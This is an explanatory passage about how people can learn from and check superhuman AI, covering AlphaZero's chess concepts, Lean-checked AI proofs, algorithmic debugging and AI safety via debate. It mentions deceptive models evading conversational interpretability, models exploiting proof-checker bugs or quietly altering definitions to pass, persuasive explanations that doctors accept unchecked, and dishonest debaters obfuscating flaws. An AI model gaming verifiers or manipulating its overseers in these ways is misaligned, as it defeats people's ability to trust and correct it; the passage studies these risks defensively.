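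### Finding a concept that has no name

The method treats a concept as a direction in the network's activations, meaning a list with one weight per activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept.

The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a line it rejected, and looked for a direction *v* such that

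*v* · *z*(preferred) > *v* · *z*(rejected) at every step,

where *z* stands for the activations and the dot for multiplying and adding. Suppose three activations are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 in the preferred line and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 in the rejected one. The weights 1, 0 and 0 give scores of 0.9 and 0.4, so that direction passes at this step. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Many directions can separate one pair of lines, so the researchers also used rejected lines that branched off at later moves, and they favoured directions in which most weights are zero.

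Most of the resulting directions were useless or familiar. To remove the useless ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn each concept from examples. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of those positions, and the researchers tested it on the rest. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This test removed 97.6% of the directions. The chosen examples also made the student better at random positions, so they may teach good chess in general as well as a particular concept.

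To remove familiar concepts, the researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first stage. At these rates, about 24 of every 1,000 candidates would survive the first stage and 17 or 18 would survive both.

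A concept that passes the second test is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games. Grandmasters may still understand it but avoid using it, for example because it is too risky when time is limited.

### Giving up the queen

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural square from which it helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead. Black attacked it by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreated to e3. White then had the position the grandmaster wanted, except that Black's pawn had moved and protected the king less well.

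Three moves later, White lets Black take the queen. Players usually value a queen at nine points, and White gets only a knight and a bishop for it, worth a total of six. Players normally make such a sacrifice for an immediate gain, but here White keeps bringing out pieces. White has the better position because Black's king is vulnerable. If the pawn had not moved to h6, the sacrifice would lose.

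A second puzzle for the same concept starts with a quiet queen move. The move prepares a pawn sacrifice near White's own king several moves later, which the grandmaster called "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive purposes, often by improving the placement of White's pieces. That description would fit a lot of strong chess, and they concede it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common. They also mapped how the concept relates to known concepts, such as control of space, but this gives only a hint of its meaning.

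### The grandmasters' scores

All four players held or had held world championship titles. In the first phase, each attempted about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
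|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the last player's gain as 6 points, but the rise from 6 of 16 (37.5%) to 7 of 15 (46.7%) is 9.2 points. Together, the players went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51.

Each player studied different concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average) of 0.12. That standard error looks too low, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for these rises and falls. A simpler check counts only the ten concepts on which scores changed. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten would be rises about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation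 but can't be ruled out.

Even if the improvement is real, the players may not have learned the concepts. Unlike the student network, the grandmasters had no comparison group. They may have noticed that the natural move was usually wrong in these puzzles and started looking for strange ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. They fairly describe the study as a proof of concept.

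*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that the study used only standard chess positions. A different chess network plays at grandmaster level in standard chess but closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. A network's knowledge may therefore depend on familiar arrangements, and a concept taught from standard positions might not carry over to unusual ones.

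The scores also measure, in a sense, how well people can inspect what AlphaZero knows, because a player who understands it should be able to predict its moves. Even after the lesson, four of the world's best players failed to predict its moves on more than half of the puzzles.

### Learning without a definition

The grandmasters learned from examples, as chess students often do, without a name or definition for any concept. Someone taught this way may play better without being able to state the rule, so anyone else who wants to check what the machine taught has little to read.

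People also learn from superhuman programs without being taught. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players improved after AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. The study covered 5.8 million moves over 71 years, according to Bau Lab's *Week 10* course notes. It is much larger than the grandmaster study, but it is observational, so it can't show whether players understood the programs' moves or just copied them.

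Chess players used to doubt programs' judgments of some strategic positions. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) reports that this doubt almost disappeared once free programs adopted neural networks, and that players began trying to understand the recommended move instead of questioning it. That is reasonable in chess, where programs have proved their strength in many games.

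People can discuss a concept that has no name by inventing a name for it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues for new words that refer to machine concepts, but warns that having a word for a concept is different from understanding it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to a language model by training only the numbers that represent each word. They then asked the model what the words meant. It described one word, which they had trained on incorrect answers, as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

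To test a description, the researchers put it in a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect on the model's output. Some descriptions contained what they call machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated but that affect the model in similar ways, so a description can pass this test without a person learning anything from it.

### A model that adapts to its student

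The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero questions, and AlphaZero had no information about what they already understood. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models as teachers that can adapt. In agentic interpretability, a model talks with a user, tracks what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the user understand the model. It also takes the initiative instead of only answering questions. Been Kim, who led the proposal, also worked on the AlphaZero study.

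Their main example is a chess tutor built on a future version of AlphaZero that can use language. The tutor might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower, positional play. It would then introduce "super_chess_37", a concept with no human name, through puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone. Researchers would test whether the player has learned the concept by measuring how often they can tell if it applies to new positions.

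The hospital's system could teach a doctor in the same way. Suppose it has learned that an unusual combination of ordinary blood results predicts a bad reaction to a drug. It could first check which results the doctor can interpret, then show pairs of patients who differ in only one of them, and finally ask the doctor to predict which new patients it would flag.

Kim and colleagues concede that this approach may give up completeness for interactivity. A conversation covers only what the teacher and student discuss, so it can miss important behaviour, especially if the model is deceptive. They recommend methods that examine the network directly for high-stakes safety work, and consider agentic interpretability most useful while models remain largely cooperative. They also suggest that researchers combine the two by altering a model's internal states during the conversation. A deceptive model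 would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see.

A cooperative model may also lack the knowledge it is supposed to teach. A commenter on the forum post by Kim and colleagues asked how the AI would get an accurate understanding of itself. In their paper, they accept that language models have little understanding of why they perform well or badly. They hope the user and the model can work this out together, with the user proposing new cases and the model showing what it does. The user would then rely more on the model's behaviour than on its opinion of itself.

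### Teaching and persuading

A good teacher can also be persuasive. If the hospital's system has learned which explanations a particular doctor understands, it has probably also learned which ones that doctor accepts without checking. It might mention a patient's allergy because this doctor finds allergies convincing, when the real influence was the ward's habits. This could happen without any intent to deceive if training rewards explanations for satisfying users.

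Kim and colleagues acknowledge that what a model infers about its user may change its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways, though they do not mention persuasion by name. One safeguard is to show users these inferences. Bau Lab's *Human Knowledge and AI Knowledge* describes a study in which people could see and adjust what a chatbot had inferred about them. Five participants found this uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy, but participants were glad that they could see and control the inferences.

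Another safeguard is to have the doctor predict what the system will recommend in cases it did not choose. A doctor who had only been persuaded would be more confident but no better at these predictions. The cases could still miss a rare, dangerous exception.

### Tests of machine teachers

Recent language models can discuss chess fluently, but their explanations often miss why a move is good. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) showed models four positions reached after Stockfish's best move and four reached after a weaker one, then asked them for features that were true of the first group and false of the second. They tested each feature on 24 new positions, which included both kinds and a third group of eight in which the best move had been played but a later mistake had lost its advantage. A useful feature should be false in that third group.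 Each feature's score was its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

In one case, GPT-5.5 proposed that White had bishops on c1 and g2. The proposal fitted the examples but was also true of all eight spoiled positions, so it scored zero. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1%. All eight models improved when they first built a collection of features by testing them on 200,000 positions, and Fable 5 reached 29.6%.

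Fifteen titled players then compared pairs of explanations and preferred the ones from the new method in 60% of 232 choices, a margin that could be due to chance. The preference was stronger where the players agreed more. But preferring an explanation doesn't show that a player learned from it, and Press and Golubev note that their score doesn't measure whether an explanation matches the engine's internal reasoning.

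QUEEN, a model described in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), comes closer to the tutor that Kim and colleagues imagined. The researchers connected a small language model to the internal states of a strong chess network and trained it to recommend moves and explain them. Its estimated rating is 2697, close to a typical grandmaster's. The researchers measured the accuracy of its recommendations by its playing strength, tested its supporting analysis on puzzles, and used language models to grade how coherent its prose was. None of these measures tests whether reading the explanations makes a person a better player.

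Studies that do test learners give modest results. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) used electrical circuits to teach people a strategy, then tested them on two related kinds of problem. It concluded that explanations written by language models were not yet enough to teach the strategy. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol levels. Those who saw how a different input would have changed the result were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the control group.

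Such experiments are expensive, so Kim and colleagues suggested using language models in place of some human learners. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* tried this with 14 models, and the results for 13 correlated positively with the human results. Simulated learners could help researchers discard poor lessons early, but they can't show that people would understand a concept no human has.

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, had 118 people work with a language model to plan solutions to problems, then carry out the solutions alone, so that the model's work could not hide gaps in their understanding. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) gave learners recommended chess moves with a useful explanation, an empty one or none, then tested them on new puzzles. The grandmaster study lacked this kind of comparison.

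A similar experiment could test whether strong players learn AlphaZero's concepts. One group would see AlphaZero's continuations for positions that illustrate the concept they would be tested on, and the other would see its continuations for unrelated positions. Both groups would get the same practice and the same warning that the obvious move may be wrong. If the first group still improved more on new puzzles, they probably learned the concept.

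## AI proofs checked by computer

The grandmasters had only AlphaZero's playing record and analysis as evidence that its moves were better than their own. In mathematics, an AI system can supply a proof, and a program called a proof checker can verify every step. People can then trust the conclusion without reading the proof or knowing how the system found it. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems this way.

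### How a proof checker works

A formal proof includes every step, even those that a proof in a journal would leave for a trained reader to fill in. Each step applies one of a few fixed rules to definitions, earlier results or axioms (statements that mathematicians accept without proof). Lean, the program that checked the best-known AI proofs of 2026, is also a programming language in which people and AI systems write the statements and their proofs.

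A very small example is the proof that 0 + *n* = *n* for every whole number *n*. Lean's definition of addition amounts to two rules:

- Rule A: *a* + 0 = *a*
- Rule B: *a* + (*b* + 1) = (*a* + *b*) + 1

Rule A covers *n* + 0 but not 0 + *n*, so the proof needs a few steps:

1. 0 + 0 = 0, by rule A.
2. Suppose that 0 + *k* = *k* for some number *k*.
3. Then 0 + (*k* + 1) = (0 + *k*) + 1, by rule B.
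4. Replacing 0 + *k* with *k*, as step 2 allows, gives 0 + (*k* + 1) = *k* + 1.
5. The statement is true for 0, and if it is true for one number it is true for the next. By the rule of induction, it is true for every *n*.

Lean verifies step 3 by matching it against rule B, with 0 in place of *a* and *k* in place of *b*. If step 4 ended in *k* + 2, the match would fail and Lean would reject the proof. A proof of a famous conjecture has far more steps, but Lean checks each one in the same way.

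The kernel is the part of Lean that does this checking. It has several thousand lines of code, while a proof can have millions. An unreliable program can write the proof, because the kernel rejects any invalid step. To rely on a theorem, a reader therefore has to trust the kernel and read the theorem's statement, including the definitions it uses. Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on, which shows whether any step was left unproved and marked "sorry".

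The kernel itself can have faults. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that bugs in Lean have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, from which any statement follows. Aaronson thinks that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws. Training could create that motive, because a model rewarded for proofs that Lean accepts would also be rewarded for finding a bug. But Aaronson saw no sign of this in November 2026. None of the AI results with a Lean proof had needed a retraction, while several without one had.

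### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematicians argued about proofs that nobody had read in full long before AI systems wrote any. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the infinitely many maps to nearly 2,000 arrangements, which a computer took more than 1,000 hours to check.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a proof in the traditional sense. Mathematicians can survey a traditional proof, meaning they can go through all of it and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody could do that with the computer's part, so Tymoczko argued that belief in the theorem rested partly on something like an experiment. The philosopher Paul Teller replied in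 1980 that surveying a proof is how people check it, not what makes it a proof.

On either view, people need some reason to think the computer made no mistake. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in a checker called Coq. The proof covered both the human part of the argument and the computer's part, so readers no longer had to trust programs written for this one problem. They still had to trust Coq's kernel, but it had already been tested on many other proofs.

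A later and far longer proof concerns whether the whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof of impossibility is about 200 terabytes long and would take about 350,000 years to read nonstop. A separate program verified the proof, but the proof doesn't explain why the limit is 7,825, beyond showing that every possible colouring fails.

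### Five pages by Claude

The shortest of the major AI proofs of 2026 settles the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. The problem concerns Hilbert space, which has lengths, angles and infinitely many dimensions. An operator is, roughly, a rule that moves all the points of the space in a regular way. For decades, mathematicians had asked whether every operator of a certain kind has an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. On 2 December, Anthropic released a proof by Claude that at least one such operator does not.

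The paper is five pages long (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, 2026), and the Lean version has 3,753 lines (Go Check Yourself, *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). Someone could read the Lean version in about three hours at three seconds a line, but it also relies on thousands of definitions and theorems in Lean's standard library.

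The auditors ran the proof through three kernels written in different programming languages. A bug in one would probably not occur in the other two, although a flaw in their shared logic would affect all three. The auditors also gave one kernel a deliberately defective version of the proof, with an axiom missing, and the kernel rejected it. Within days of the release, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation of Claude's construction, so people have an account they can follow as well as the computer check.

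### Longer proofs and slower understanding

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A cube has six faces in three dimensions, and a path of at most 6 − 3 = 3 edges joins any two of its corners. Warren Hirsch suggested in 1957 that the number of faces minus the number of dimensions was always enough edges to join two corners of a polytope. Francisco Santos found an exception in 2010, which left a weaker conjecture that some polynomial formula in those two numbers limits how many edges are needed. OpenAI's model proved in November 2026 that no such formula exists.

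The OpenAI system's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is 57 pages long (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). Huiberts accepts the result because it has a Lean proof, but admits to not having looked at the argument (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). An AI system told Huiberts that the number of dimensions of the smallest polytope in the construction would take about ten billion billion digits to write down, so nobody can examine the example directly. Kalai, who led a public attempt to settle the question in 2010, reports that a colleague is organizing an online seminar to study the new work (2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*).

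The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to have been harder to absorb. The conjecture concerns how close fast algorithms can get to the best solution of a problem. For example, suppose an organizer wants to split people into two groups so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible are separated. A known fast method always separates at least about 87.8% of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, improving on that guarantee is as hard as a large class of problems that most researchers believe no fast algorithm can solve. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture, and the company released the proof on 6 October with hundreds of other results.

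The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture had a Lean proof but that apparently almost nobody had understood any of the new proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, called the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied despite known obstacles, and its central construction was unlike those specialists had been trying. These are first impressions from the evening of the release, and she also expected to learn a lot from the proof.

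Moshkovitz gave the paper to GPT-6 Astra and asked what one of the paper's main components was supposed to achieve. The model assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper. Like other self-explanations, this one could be wrong, but if it includes a precise claim about the component, someone can state that claim in Lean and have a model try to prove it. A model's claim that it chose doxycycline because of an allergy can't be tested this way.

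Some of the difficulty is just bad writing. Quanta Magazine quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid calling a nearly 100-page paper on the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, written with Claude, "so poorly written". In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better exposition and citations in future releases.

A proof's length is a poor guide to how well people understand the result. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, by Anthropic's count, but it follows the argument that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor published in 1995, which number theorists have studied ever since. The original proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not much longer, at 17.4 million lines, which would fill more than 250,000 pages (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). But it came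 with no written paper, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct its ideas themselves, which may take years.

Claude later made that proof far shorter, as the first section described. Shortening a formal proof is safer than summarizing a chain of thought. A summary can leave out the decisive step without anyone noticing, whereas the kernel checks the shortened proof from the beginning and rejects it if a necessary step is missing. People can therefore have AI systems rewrite a proof many times to try to make it clearer, without risking its correctness.

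### Why STOC asks for videos

STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, introduced new rules for 2027. Its committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools let people produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. Such authors probably couldn't explain their results or answer questions about them. The committee worries about too many submissions to discuss properly, more mediocre papers, and talks by people who don't understand their own work, but it doesn't list false proofs among its concerns.

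Each paper now needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears and explains the main ideas. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare slides and organize the talk, but an author has to present it, and the talk should reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The committee also limited each author to five papers and made all submissions public, with authors' names required.

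The two previous conferences had received about 800 submissions each. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and possibly many more without the new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions even with the rules.

A recorded talk is an imperfect test of understanding, because nobody can interrupt with a question and an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote. A live examination would be harder to pass by rehearsing, but it would also take much more time. At 25 minutes each, the videos alone amount to almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. The requirement should at least discourage people from submitting papers that they can't explain at all.

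### Checking the statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement expresses the intended conjecture. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that a mistake in that judgment produces a theorem that is "true and off target", with no error message.

In the invariant subspace problem, the subspace has to be closed, which means that it includes every point that its own points come arbitrarily close to. Without that condition the question is easy. If you apply the operator repeatedly to any point other than zero and collect all finite combinations of the results, the operator turns each combination into another one. Together the combinations never fill the whole of Hilbert space, so every operator has an invariant subspace if the subspace doesn't have to be closed. Go Check Yourself traced each term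 in Claude's formal statement back to the standard library and confirmed that "closed" was there. When the auditors deleted it, the proof failed, as it should.

Definitions can also differ from ordinary usage. Lean's library sets 1 ÷ 0 equal to 0 because this convention simplifies many proofs. If someone asked an AI to prove in Lean that some number *x* satisfies 1 ÷ *x* = 0, it could give a valid proof using *x* = 0, though most mathematicians would say no such number exists.

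A program called comparator removes part of this risk. According to Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean software, people put the intended statement in a separate file that uses only the standard library. Comparator then certifies that the proof establishes exactly that statement, so an AI can't succeed by quietly changing a definition. Someone still has to read the file, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

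Reading a formal theorem may require an expert. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes how Claude formalized a theorem in financial mathematics while Traytel was on holiday. Claude worked for three weeks, mostly with encouragement to keep going, and produced more than 100,000 lines for the proof checker Isabelle. Traytel, who works on such tools, admits to being "quite clueless" about the subject. Isabelle could confirm the proof without any expertise in finance, but judging whether the formal theorem matches the original takes some knowledge of the field.

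### Knowledge without a formal statement

The theorem in Traytel's example concerns portfolios that beat the market under certain mathematical assumptions. Isabelle can verify that the conclusion follows from those assumptions, but not that real share prices satisfy them.

The hospital could use a proof checker in a similar way. It could put a small program between the AI system and the doctor to block any drug with an ingredient on the patient's allergy list. Engineers could prove that this program never lets such a drug through, whatever the neural network recommends. But the proof would depend on the program's table of ingredients being correct. If the table didn't list amoxicillin as an ingredient of co-amoxiclav, the program would behave as proved and still let co-amoxiclav through for a patient allergic to amoxicillin.

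Whether doxycycline is the best drug for a particular patient depends on clinical trials, on which bacteria are common locally and on what the patient wants. Doctors have no agreed axioms to derive the answer from. Rules like Cyc's could not serve as axioms, because most have exceptions. For most questions about the world, an AI has to argue in ordinary language, and people have to check the argument in other ways, such as sampling its steps or having another AI dispute them.

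## Finding the fault in reasoning too long to read

Suppose the hospital asks its AI system how much of each antibiotic to buy for the winter. The system works through patient records, clinical trials and infection counts, writes a million steps of reasoning, and recommends buying almost no amoxicillin. The pharmacist knows this must be wrong, because doctors there prescribe amoxicillin every day. A proof checker can't test the steps, because they are in ordinary language rather than a formal proof. Reading them all without a break would take about five weeks.

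### Twenty questions for a million steps

Programmers have had a method for this kind of problem since 1982, when the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro described algorithmic debugging in a thesis. A debugging program repeatedly shows a person an intermediate result, and the person judges whether it is right. *FDG* (2021) explains that the debugger arranges the computation as a tree, with the final result at the root and a branch for the steps behind each result it depends on.

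If the person says an intermediate result is wrong, the branch that produced it must contain a fault, so the debugger searches there. If the result is right, the debugger discards the branch. The search ends at a step that produced a wrong result from correct inputs.

The hospital's recommendation might depend on two results, each with about half a million steps behind it. One is a forecast that 4,000 patients will have pneumonia, and the other is an estimate that only 5% of them can take amoxicillin. The pharmacist compares the forecast with previous winters and accepts it, which leaves half the steps to check. The pharmacist then asks about the results behind the 5% estimate and eventually finds the fault between two steps. The first is a correct observation that most patients' records have no entry under "penicillin allergy", and the second is the mistaken conclusion that these patients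 are allergic.

If each question halves the remaining steps, 20 questions narrow about a million steps to one, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A billion steps would need only about ten more questions. Shapiro's procedure therefore asks about the result whose branch contains as close as possible to half of the remaining steps. Insa and Silva (2011), in *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)*, showed that even an improved form of this procedure did not always choose the best question, and gave a version that does.

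How many checks this saves depends on how the reasoning is structured. If a conclusion directly combines a thousand separate results, finding that one is right rules out only that one, and the pharmacist may have to check nearly all thousand.

### Questions that people can answer

The search also relies on the record showing how the model reached its recommendation. A language model's written reasoning may not show this, so the pharmacist might find a real mistake in the text, correct it, and get the same recommendation again.

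Someone also has to be able to answer each question. *On Feasibility of Declarative Diagnosis* (2023) warns that the number of questions alone is not a realistic measure of the effort. Checking that 5% of 4,000 is 200 takes a second, while checking that only 5% of patients can take amoxicillin could take a week. The early questions remove the most steps but tend to be the hardest, because they concern results with the most reasoning behind them.

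In *Research with AI Agents*, Lotz and Wenzel (2026) consider the full records of complex AI agents too long for people to review. They describe a cancer decision-support system that links each intermediate step to a named source, so a doctor can check how the steps fit together without reconstructing all the model's reasoning.

Omissions are harder to find than false statements. Shapiro also gave a procedure for cases where a program fails to produce an answer it should, but the person must judge whether a set of results is complete. The expert who used TEIRESIAS faced the same difficulty when every rule on the screen was correct and the fault was that a rule was missing.

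One wrong answer can send the search into the wrong branch. If each of the pharmacist's 20 answers independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36%. Asking three people each question and taking the majority answer would raise this to about 86%. One sign that a search has gone wrong is that it ends at a step that looks sound.

### Two systems that choose where to look

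The pharmacist had to suspect the recommendation and then judge large intermediate results. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving most of this work to two opposed AI systems. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person then judges which gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

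Their example of how this saves work is a debate about the number of primes in a range. Suppose one system, Alice, claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. Alice must also give a figure for each half of the range. If Alice gives the correct figure for the lower half, 41,538, then to match the total Alice must claim 36,961 for the upper half, which is one too many. The other system, Bob, points to the upper half, and Alice must split that too. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

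This is like the pharmacist's search, except that Bob decides which half is wrong. The judge only has to check some additions and one prime number. The method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call central and regard as something to test in each setting.

They also prove a result about which problems a debate can settle. Let *H* be the judge, who can do only calculations whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In a debate of three statements about a question *q*, Alice can force a win if

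there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, there is a *z* for which *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*, *z*) = "Alice wins".

Here *x* and *z* are Alice's statements and *y* is Bob's reply. With only one statement, the judge can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. If the number of statements can grow with the size of the problem, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

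The proof assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy rather than a forecast. Later work has measured how little the judge needs to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a calculation made of *s* simple logical operations, each with two inputs. They prove that the judge needs to read at most

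log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

For a computation of about a million operations, the judge reads 23 bits. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob gives the location of one that is wrong. The judge reads that location, which takes 20 bits, and then Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs, which take one bit each. However, the proof requires operations with a definite right answer, and few steps in an argument about antibiotics have one.

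### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob can win these debates only by finding the mistake. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, and Bob has run a quick test that proves it isn't but doesn't reveal any factors. Alice divides her claim into two statements, that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and that there is none in the upper half. Bob knows that at least one is false but not which, and he loses the debate if he attacks a true one. It would take about 1,000 halvings to reach a single number, so Bob will almost certainly guess wrong before then.

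This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts that are too hard to check, and the honest one can't locate the flaw in the argument even though both know it exists. In the prime example the judge could run the quick test, but most questions have no such test. A system might defend an unsafe drug with a thousand estimates of its side effects, each slightly too low. Bob could know that the total is wrong without being able to show that any one estimate is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that the problem arose in experiments without anyone designing it.

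One proposed form of debate doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then has to choose a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. In the prime example, Bob could give each half a probability of 50%, which leaves Alice's claim without support. To win, Alice would have to show that one of these probabilities is wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either.

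Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Many correct arguments aren't stable. If a conclusion depends on a thousand independent claims that each have a 99.99% chance of being true, it has a 90% chance of being true. If each claim has a 99.9% chance, the conclusion's chance falls to 37%. Few people could tell these two cases apart by examining the claims.

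The protocol may therefore reject a long, correct argument in which every step has to hold. This makes it less useful but not less safe, because the stability condition isn't needed for catching false arguments. A prover can avoid this by finding an argument with more independent support, just as a programmer can run enough tests that no single one is decisive. The July 2026 version of the proof fixes an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

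### Debates with human and AI judges

Experiments so far have mostly tested the simpler question of whether a short debate helps a judge choose the right answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, which could be false.

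| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The improvement for people is unlikely to be due to chance, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing. Their accuracy began below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant in their own test. An earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate improved people's accuracy, by 6.9%, while a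 single adviser did not.

Whether a critic helps an AI judge depends on the models involved. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a weaker model judge a stronger one's solutions to programming and logic problems, with another copy of the stronger model as critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarizing it. Five pairings are too few to establish that a critic generally helps under these conditions, so this remains a hypothesis. Extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so these experiments provide no evidence for the long exchanges that the theory relies on.

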